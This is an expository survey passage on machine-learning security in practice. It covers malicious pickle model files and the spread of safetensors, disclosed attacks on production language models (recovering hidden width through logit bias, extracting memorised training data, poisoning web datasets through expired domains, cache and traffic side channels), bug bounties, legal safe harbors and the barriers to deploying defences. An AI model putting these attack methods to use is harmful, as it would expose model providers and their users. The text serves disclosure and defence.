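On transformers, the design behind today's language models, JAX-Privacy and Opacus are fairly close in speed. JAX-Privacy's developers ran the comparison on a single consumer graphics card with both libraries' default settings, and an Opacus expert might well get better results. Still, none of the JAX-Privacy figures suggests that speed alone should now rule out private training, at least for models of this size.

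A shared library is also safer, because mistakes in private training are easy to miss. Most bugs make a model worse, so somebody notices. But if a programmer forgets to clip some of the gradients, the model still trains smoothly and may even become more accurate, though the privacy guarantee no longer holds. The usual proof also assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. Most code, even by careful researchers, instead shuffles the data and takes batches in order, because large datasets used to be hard to read in random order. This rarely affects accuracy, but it invalidates the stated guarantee. JAX-Privacy provides the random sampling that the proof assumes, and users decide whether to use it.

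The library also includes tests that plant unusual examples in the data and then try membership inference on them. If an attack reveals more than the privacy guarantee allows, there is a bug somewhere, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there are no bugs.

There is good evidence that Google has used public privacy tools internally. McKenna and colleagues report that Google used JAX-Privacy to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, and to fine-tune larger models on thousands of machines. They also credit TensorFlow Privacy with helping to bring private training into production, but don't say how many products used it.

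### Model files that can run code

Tools for sharing models carry a more ordinary risk. Developers often download a trained model instead of making one, most often from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. For years the usual file format was *pickle*, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which can import and call almost any Python function. Legitimate files use these calls to reassemble the model. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or open a connection to the victim's computer as soon as the file loads. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several discoveries of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

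Hugging Face released *safetensors* in September 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, type and size of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads the file correctly won't execute code from it. The file also can't hold the model's architecture or other Python objects, so these have to come from somewhere else. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the numbers.

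In the latest measurement of pickle's use, *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9 per cent of repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21 per cent had no other format. The newer study excluded older repositories, which are still on Hugging Face, so the two figures don't show that pickle's overall share fell from 45 to 9 per cent. They do suggest that people who publish a popular model today seldom choose pickle.

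Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to figures repeated in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the counts don't show which file anyone loaded. The other 400 million or so are more worrying because they were from repositories with only pickle.

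People who load these files have two main protections, and both cause trouble for honest users. One is PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, which permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4 per cent had at least one model that this loader blocks. Some libraries therefore turn it off, including the text-processing library flair. A user who follows flair's instructions loses the protection without choosing to.

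The other protection is a scanner that looks for suspicious functions before anyone loads the file. Hugging Face shows scan results on its site. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' sample, 34 per cent carried a "caution" label and 21 files carried an "unsafe" label, but the researchers counted all 21 as harmless. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see that many warnings have little reason to take them seriously, and attackers have also found ways to hide files from scanners. The researchers' own scanner had a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent and caught all 92 malicious files, but they assembled the test set themselves.

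### Why safetensors spread

Few defences against attacks on models have spread as far as the safetensors file format, and concern about security is only part of the explanation. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still in use in 2024. Developers had added safetensors files in 418 updates, and in 95.7 per cent of these they accepted a file prepared by Hugging Face's automatic converter. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7 per cent also kept the old file.

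Across some 35,000 repositories, owners accepted 13.9 per cent of the converter's proposals and left 83.5 per cent open. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, so many owners had never asked for one. Some who tried the converter reported broken or less accurate models. It also had to open untrusted pickle files to convert them, and in February 2024 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use this to hijack the converter.

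Persuading owners one by one therefore achieved little. Pickle's share of new models is low most likely because Hugging Face controlled both the safetensors format and the site where people share models. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format on that site, and the company is working with PyTorch's developers on using it in PyTorch itself. Developers who accept the default get the safer file even if they know nothing about pickle.

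Users also notice that safetensors loads models faster. It can load part of a model without reading the whole file, and it speeds up loading across several chips. In Casey and colleagues' study, one developer told another that the point was faster loading more than precaution. Product teams will adopt such a file format more readily than a robust image classifier, since few would accept lower ordinary accuracy in exchange for protection against an attack they have never seen.

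The problem was also easier to solve completely. The designers of safetensors only had to leave out the ability to run code, which legitimate models mostly didn't need, rather than anticipate every future attack.

Defaults matter because developers rarely add their own checks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source projects for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, mostly because of file formats and hidden code. They found 22.1 per cent of these models in use, across more than 5,000 code repositories. In the recurring code patterns they extracted, nobody verified where a model came from or cleaned the file before loading it. Developers relied on the framework's default behaviour or switched off its protection. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and a mention in public code may come from an abandoned experiment,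 so the study is better evidence of how developers handle risky files than of how many products are exposed.

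## Reporting attacks to companies and the product changes that follow

Most researchers who find a flaw in a commercial model follow *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the affected company and giving it time to act before publishing. This is the fastest route from paper to product. A report can change a product in two months, whereas Safetensors needed several years, and the backing of the largest model-sharing site, to become the default there. Disclosure works much better for some flaws than for others.

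### Recovering a model's hidden width

OpenAI and Google publish very little about the size of their models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the models' outputs to work out their undisclosed *hidden width*, the length of the list of numbers that a model computes just before it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). Larger models tend to be wider, so the width gives a rough idea of the total number of parameters.

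The model's last layer multiplies that list by a matrix $W$ to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much longer than the list. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the lists in Meta's LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Three prompts produce three hidden lists, the columns of $H$, and the model's scores are the columns of $Q$:

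$$Q = WH = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\2&1&0\\3&4&5\\0&5&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

An outsider who sees only $Q$ can notice that the third column is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the model computes all four scores from just two hidden numbers. The largest number of columns that are not mixtures of one another is the *rank* of $Q$, here 2. For a model of width $h$,

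$$\operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h,$$

and the two are almost always equal once there are at least $h$ varied prompts.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers measured how much each independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sharp drop. They tested this on six open models whose widths they knew, and the estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they got 757 and found that the model effectively used only that many dimensions.

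The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also had an option called *logit bias*, which let developers control the model's output by raising or lowering the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could use this option to raise unlikely tokens into the top five, then calculate their original scores from the returned probabilities.

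| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers withheld the two GPT-3.5 widths. They reported the attack to every vulnerable service they knew of. By the time they published in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

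The paper discusses several possible fixes but does not specify which ones the companies chose. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but break products that depend on it. A company could instead refuse requests that both use logit bias and ask for probabilities. That would inconvenience fewer developers and make the attack about ten times as expensive, though a determined attacker could still carry it out.

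The leak did little harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer and no obvious way to extract the layer before it. Distillation is a bigger threat to these companies, and they can't stop it by removing an API option because it needs only a model's ordinary answers.

### Memorised text and expired domains

On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output text from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that they recovered over 10,000 training examples this way for \$200, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing.

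The researchers' disclosure statement doesn't mention a fix. OpenAI could block this kind of prompt, but the memorised text would still be in the model. The researchers also extracted training data from all nine open models in their main comparison, which suggests the cause is how language models learn.

Attackers could also tamper with training data before any model was trained on it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that \$60 would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images.

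A poisoning attack can succeed with even less. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025 per cent, and the resulting model mislabelled a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any poisoned images, counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anybody had carried out such an attack.

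The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. That downloader made about three-quarters of the requests they received.

Checking the hashes stops the attack, but it can also discard most of a dataset's images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably just resized or re-encoded most of the others. Anyone who turns on the check therefore loses about 62 per cent of the images still online. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

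The researchers also warned Wikipedia about its regular snapshots, which many developers use to train models. The snapshots follow a predictable timetable, so a vandal could edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it, leaving moderators too little time to correct it first. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change in response.

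### Leaks through response times and network traffic

Some providers save computing time by storing their work on a prompt in a *cache* and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can tell from a fast answer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in response time at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. They reported their findings to the eight providers in October and gave them 60 days. At least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation. Before the paper came out in February 2025, OpenAI had fixed the affected model, which converts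 text into numbers for uses such as search.

The researchers could test a guess about someone's prompt but could not reconstruct an unknown one. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat models' caches among members of the same organisation. The researchers didn't count this as a vulnerability because both companies had documented it, although an employee could in principle use it to learn something about the chief executive's prompts.

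Network traffic can also reveal what people discuss with a chatbot. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as they write it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise from this traffic when someone had asked about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, the best classifier scored over 98 per cent, where 100 means perfectly separating these conversations from others.

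McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked at Microsoft, began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never replied. The paper, published in November, puts the number of providers notified at 28, but the 28 models came from only 11 providers, so this may be a count of models.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. The cloud company Cloudflare introduced the same defence in March 2024, after an earlier attack used token lengths to reconstruct answers. The defence had been public for well over a year when OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it, after someone reported the problem to them directly.

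On one model hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical for now. They may be right, since an eavesdropper looking for one conversation in 10,000 can't tolerate many false alarms. But researchers keep finding leaks of this kind. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack that exploits a technique for speeding up models. When the model's output varied little, the attack was over 75 per cent accurate on test systems at identifying which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

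### What the quick fixes had in common

Companies acted fastest on flaws that had a narrow cause, that one company could fix alone, and that had a fix with few drawbacks. For example, a provider can separate its customers' caches on its own, and it keeps most of the speed gained from caching because unrelated customers rarely send long prompts with the same opening. Padding an answer mainly uses some extra bandwidth.

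Fixing the image datasets required action from more people. After the maintainers published hashes and the downloader could check them, each user still had to turn the check on and accept losing the pictures that failed it. Memorisation of training data doesn't have a narrow cause, and OpenAI might have had to train a different model to remove it.

Companies don't always make a fix, even when it is easy. Any provider in the Whisper Leak study could have padded its answers, but some chose not to. The people who reported these attacks also tended to be unusually well connected. Most of the researchers who recovered the hidden widths worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, while McDonald and Bar Or had help from Microsoft's security response centre. The cache audit came from a team at Stanford, so outsiders can get results too, but nobody knows how many other reports went unanswered.

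### Deadlines, bounties and CVE numbers

A deadline gives a company time to fix a flaw and a reason not to delay. Nasr and colleagues gave the 90 days that are usual in software security. The cache researchers set a deadline of 60 days but waited longer. The first companies told about Whisper Leak had about five months. These periods are long enough to change an interface but may be too short to train and test a new model.

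*Bug bounties* pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their rules influence which flaws people look for. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that its existing security programme didn't cover. It accepts reports of prompt injection that makes an agent leak data or take a harmful action, and reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. In September, OpenAI described a distillation campaign whose operators sought the same kind of information.

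OpenAI's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. It also excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting a model to use rude language. OpenAI may still pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition favours the kinds of flaws that companies already fix quickly.

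A prompt injection must also work at least 50 per cent of the time to qualify. The rule spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious attacks. An attacker whose injection works only 10 per cent of the time still has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Other companies accept different kinds of reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three in its vulnerability programme, and has a separate channel for content violations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name to identify it. Developers said they also needed the version and how the person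 had accessed it, since a model may behave differently on a website than inside another company's product.

Security teams track ordinary software flaws by CVE number, a public identifier for a particular flaw in a particular product. Companies can use these numbers to check whether the software they run is affected. The numbers work well for a flaw in a library that loads model files, but less well for a jailbreak, which may succeed against a dozen models without a faulty line of code in any of them. Longpre and colleagues therefore designed their reports to be compatible with CVE for conventional vulnerabilities and with AVID, a separate database, for flaws specific to AI. They also found that many AI researchers had never heard of the agencies that coordinate reports of software flaws.

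### Legal risk for outside testers

In the United States, someone who tests a company's system without permission may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under this law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who studies a chatbot's harmful answers, for example, may not be doing security research as prosecutors understand it. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher.

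A company can also close the tester's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. It objected to policies at Meta and Anthropic that let the company alone decide who had acted in good faith.

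In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary standard for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Under the guidance for HackerOne's general safe harbor, companies and researchers should settle disagreements about good faith by looking to common practice in security research. This partly answers the objection to Meta's and Anthropic's policies, but the standard protects only people who test the systems of a company that has adopted it.

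Legal risk also affects which systems researchers study. Carlini and colleagues tried to recover hidden widths only from OpenAI's commercial models because they could not get permission in advance for any others. A researcher without contacts who can arrange permission has to take the legal risk or study something else.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In March 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, security, law and policy published a plan, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, stating how to reproduce the flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they occur. A company could then assess a report of an injection that works 10 per cent of the time instead of automatically rejecting it. Developers would offer legal protection to good-faith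 testers and extend their bounties to safety flaws.

The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward each report to the companies and agencies affected and set a date for making it public. A researcher may not know everyone who needs to hear about a flaw, because flaws often transfer between models and many companies build products on someone else's model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supported the proposal and suggested that organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for instance, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

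Parts of this plan now exist. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool with the same name as the 2026 paper, has a form with six required fields and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop it, and several of those involved have promised to connect their systems to it. But FLARE-AI doesn't store reports or set publication dates, so it does only part of what the centre would do. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

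HackerOne's standard provides some of the legal protection that the plan called for. OpenAI's new bounty covers some safety flaws but excludes most jailbreaks. Both fit the proposals, but this doesn't show that the proposals caused them.

### Whether to publish the details

The main argument for publishing an attack is that other people may find it anyway. A second team discovered the leak of hidden widths at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues. Several people independently found the trick behind the ChatGPT attack in early August 2023, weeks before Nasr and colleagues reported it to OpenAI. Those people didn't realise that the text it produced came from training data. These are only two cases, but they suggest that keeping quiet about a flaw won't keep it secret for long. Publication also informs companies that the researchers didn't contact, and lets outsiders check whether a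 fix works.

The main argument against publishing is that some companies may still be vulnerable. When McDonald and Bar Or released their paper and code, some providers had refused to act, which left their customers exposed to anyone who could follow the method. But without publication, those customers would not have known about the risk. The problem is worse for flaws that transfer between models, because a fix by one company doesn't make publication safe for the rest. Longpre and colleagues also warn that collecting unpublished reports in one place would give attackers a reason to break in.

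Researchers can sometimes publish a method without its most sensitive results. Carlini and colleagues explained their attack in full but withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models and did not extract those models' last layers. Withholding the sensitive part is harder with a jailbreak, because the prompt other researchers need to check that it works is also all an attacker needs.

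## Why organisations do or do not deploy defences

Most organisations that use machine learning never receive a report of a flaw to fix, so someone inside has to decide that an attack is likely enough to justify a defence, then find the time and money for it. Studies since 2020 suggest that this seldom happens. It is harder to say how often organisations are wrong not to deploy a defence, because defences are expensive and many models have no obvious attacker.

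### What practitioners knew before ChatGPT

Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

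When researchers asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt them most, 10 chose poisoning, 6 chose model theft and only 2 chose adversarial examples, the subject of most academic work. Many security analysts were used to large companies testing their software, so they assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so a typical organisation was probably even less prepared.

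*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) analysed 83 practitioners' answers to an online survey. About a quarter had never heard of any of the four attacks it described. About 65 per cent called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more about the subject than the rest. Knowledge correlated moderately with years of experience (0.36), but not significantly with formal education or company size. Only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the survey finished it. Its introduction mentioned security and privacy, so it probably attracted people who already cared about them.

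*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups, who drew their systems and marked where an attacker might strike. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One thought that poisoning the data would require breaking into Google's cloud infrastructure, when a user could upload bad data. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four considered the problem somebody else's responsibility.

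The interviews also showed that some companies had people check their data, or retrained their models regularly, to improve accuracy. These practices make attacks harder too, but few of the people involved thought of them as defences, so a survey could easily miss them. Nobody from a large company took part, because the two multinationals that the researchers approached refused after internal risk assessments.

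*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which came before the same group's survey of 271 practitioners, asked 139 people whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five of their descriptions fitted an attack on a model, and in two of those cases the respondent doubted it was deliberate. In another of the five, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

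In one survey, organisations had more safeguards, such as documentation and incident-response plans, if someone had already circumvented their systems, if they expected an attack, or if they had used machine learning for longer. Their size made no significant difference. Organisations seem to add safeguards after something goes wrong, but a single survey can't show which came first. Those with more safeguards may also notice more attacks.

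### Three barriers inside companies

These studies showed that defences were rare. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried to find out why in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security, and interviewed them for an average of 80 minutes each. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

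The first barrier was that nobody gave the participants a reason to learn about attacks on models. They had too much to keep up with, so they learned what a project, a compulsory course or a degree required, which almost never included these attacks. Company security training dealt with passwords and phishing. Several participants had heard of the subject only through podcasts, blogs or social media, which tended to describe attacks and leave out the defences. Three had come across it at university, but none of them could describe a specific defence. Research papers were little help, and one participant guessed that one in ten practitioners could read them.

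That participant worked on military data and was the only one whose projects explicitly took such attacks into account. Even on those projects, the clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real.

The second barrier was that practitioners couldn't assess their own risk. Only one had tested a model against attack before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model, which is a good way to find ordinary errors but is unlikely to turn up a carefully computed adversarial example. Some watched for changes in their data or waited for customers to complain. Either method might reveal a heavy poisoning attack, though probably after it had done damage.

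Misunderstandings led some participants to underestimate the risk. One participant's company let outsiders query its models over the internet, but the participant believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to create adversarial examples. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team as the first line of defence. But the bank's clients were allowed to query the model, so a dishonest client could use its outputs to learn about the training data even if the security team kept intruders out of the network.

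The third barrier was that nobody was clearly responsible. The people who prepared data often didn't know what the models would do with it, and the people who trained models often didn't know where the data came from or whether anyone had checked it. This matters for backdoors, which enter with the data but show their effect only in the finished product. When Mink and colleagues asked who should deal with such problems, different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company.

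Even a team that wanted a defence had to find the resources. The participant in military work estimated that it would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Others had no time in their projects, or had customers who would not accept a less accurate model. None of the 21 participants knew of any of the available tools, although CleverHans and ART had been available for years. Several said they would look for a defence in the Python packages or cloud services they already used, which is consistent with how safetensors spread.

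Mink and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility explicitly, supporting "champions" who promote security within their own teams, and starting with lightweight monitoring. These suggestions are sensible, and champions have worked in ordinary software development, but the study didn't test whether any of the three measures leads a machine-learning team to deploy a defence.

The interviews give good reasons for the lack of defences but do not show how common each reason is. Freelancers may see only part of an organisation, and the researchers did not interview the security teams that participants said they relied on. Some participants worked on forecasting sales or detecting faulty car parts, where it is not obvious who would attack the model, so the lack of a defence may not be a failure.

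*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not significantly related to concern. This agrees with the earlier interviews but adds little to them, because the sample is tiny and some of the published percentages, such as 68 per cent, are impossible with 12 people.

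### What a defence costs

The best-documented drawback of robust models is the loss of ordinary accuracy seen on RobustBench. They also take much more computing to train. The usual method attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) gives a much higher figure of 100 to over 1,000 times, but bases it on a 2018 paper. A company that retrains its model every quarter has to repeat this extra computing each time, along with its security tests.

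Other defences add computation or delay each time somebody uses the model. Randomised smoothing, for instance, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common result. With 100 copies, each answer needs about 100 times the computation. A check that takes half a second may be fine for a single question to a chatbot, but it adds ten seconds to an agent's task if the agent must wait for it at 20 steps.

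Defences can also conflict. Frequent retraining makes evasion harder because an attack on last month's model may not work on this month's. But if the new training data comes straight from users, it also gives poisoners more opportunities. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from live Twitter conversations in 2016, and users soon taught it to post racist messages. Having a person approve each update would reduce the danger but slow retraining. Monitoring has a similar drawback. A log of customers' queries helps a company notice model extraction, but it also gives the company more private data to protect.

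Finally, detectors raise false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of honest requests. It will catch 95 attacks and flag 9,999 honest requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, the company needs about 42 people working eight hours a day.

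In general, if a share $q$ of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of honest requests, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)f}.$$

The table applies this to the same detector at different rates of attack.

| Attacks per million requests | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
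| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A detector that works well for a service with many fraudsters can therefore be nearly useless for one that is rarely attacked. In the first row, blocking every flagged request would turn away about 105 honest customers for each attack stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than 105 times as much as a wrongly blocked request. A milder response, such as Facebook's lower rate limits, makes false alarms less harmful. The company could also run a second detector on the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 honest requests would remain, which a few people could check in a morning. In practice, however, two detectors often misclassify the same requests.

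### When it makes sense to leave a model undefended

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not build robust models, because cheaper controls elsewhere in the system reduce the risk enough. They begin with a more general version of the RobustBench calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The difference between their error rates is then

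$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A)+p}_{\text{ordinary model}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-A+z)}_{\text{robust model}} \;=\; pA - z.$$

If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, and an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate on the rest but wrong on every attack, a robust model makes fewer mistakes only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, which is generous, since real robust models still make many mistakes under attack.

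It also has to earn back its development cost. If it costs an extra $D$ to build, each mistake costs $c$, and the company makes $N$ predictions with it, it pays for itself when

$$Nc\,(pA - z) > D.$$

Suppose that the robust model has a one-off cost $D$ of \$100,000, each wrong prediction costs $c$ = \$10, and the model gives up half a percentage point of accuracy. If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the model saves 4.5 cents per prediction and pays for itself after about 2.2 million predictions. If the company then starts to require a credit card at sign-up and attacks fall to 0.4 per cent of inputs, the model loses 1.2 cents per prediction, however long the company uses it.

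Raff, Benaroch and Farris suggest several controls of this kind. A company can add hand-written rules that an attacker also has to satisfy. It can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later tampering but doesn't help if the data was bad when it arrived. It can also have experts check a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. If they check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, the company can be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1 per cent of inputs, provided the experts would recognise one.

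The researchers' best example is a fraud against a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals used deepfakes to animate other people's photographs and obtained \$77 million. The researchers advised using fingerprints, or registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, rather than improving the face-recognition model.

The argument is weaker when a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake. For example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as any other mistake, the robust model in the first example can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. The researchers accept that governments, banks and companies whose models many others depend on may need robust models.

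Raff, Benaroch and Farris also make an exception for products that attackers can study without supervision. In 2019, researchers found that the antivirus product Cylance classified malicious files as safe if they contained certain text from its list of trusted software. Sign-up checks and rate limits would not have helped, because anyone could buy the product and examine it at home. Raff and his colleagues considered a more robust model one of the only workable remedies.

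Some of their estimates now look wrong. They put the likelihood of poisoning near zero, but the cheap attack on web-image datasets became public the same year. They also saw little reason to steal a model, because the copy would always lag behind the original, but by 2026 Anthropic was accusing competitors of copying Claude on a large scale. The value of $p$ can also change. As companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model may become the easiest way in, so the researchers recommend keeping robustness in long-term plans.

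The most serious difficulty is that companies seldom have the numbers they need to judge the risk. Accepting a risk is reasonable if someone has estimated it and checked that the other controls work. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants had done neither, and none monitored for attacks, so they could not estimate $p$. Some probably made the right choice by accident. Others, such as the participant whose company offered its models over the internet, may have been relying on protection that didn't exist.

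### Teams that build on language models

Most of this evidence comes from people who trained their own models to predict or classify things. Many teams now build products on somebody else's language model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who do this by writing prompts and connecting the model to a product. Such a team usually can't make the model itself more robust, so the supplier bears the cost of robust training. In 2020, some customers of cloud machine-learning services already expected the provider to handle security. This assumption is riskier with agents, because the customer often decides which files an agent can read and which tools it can use.

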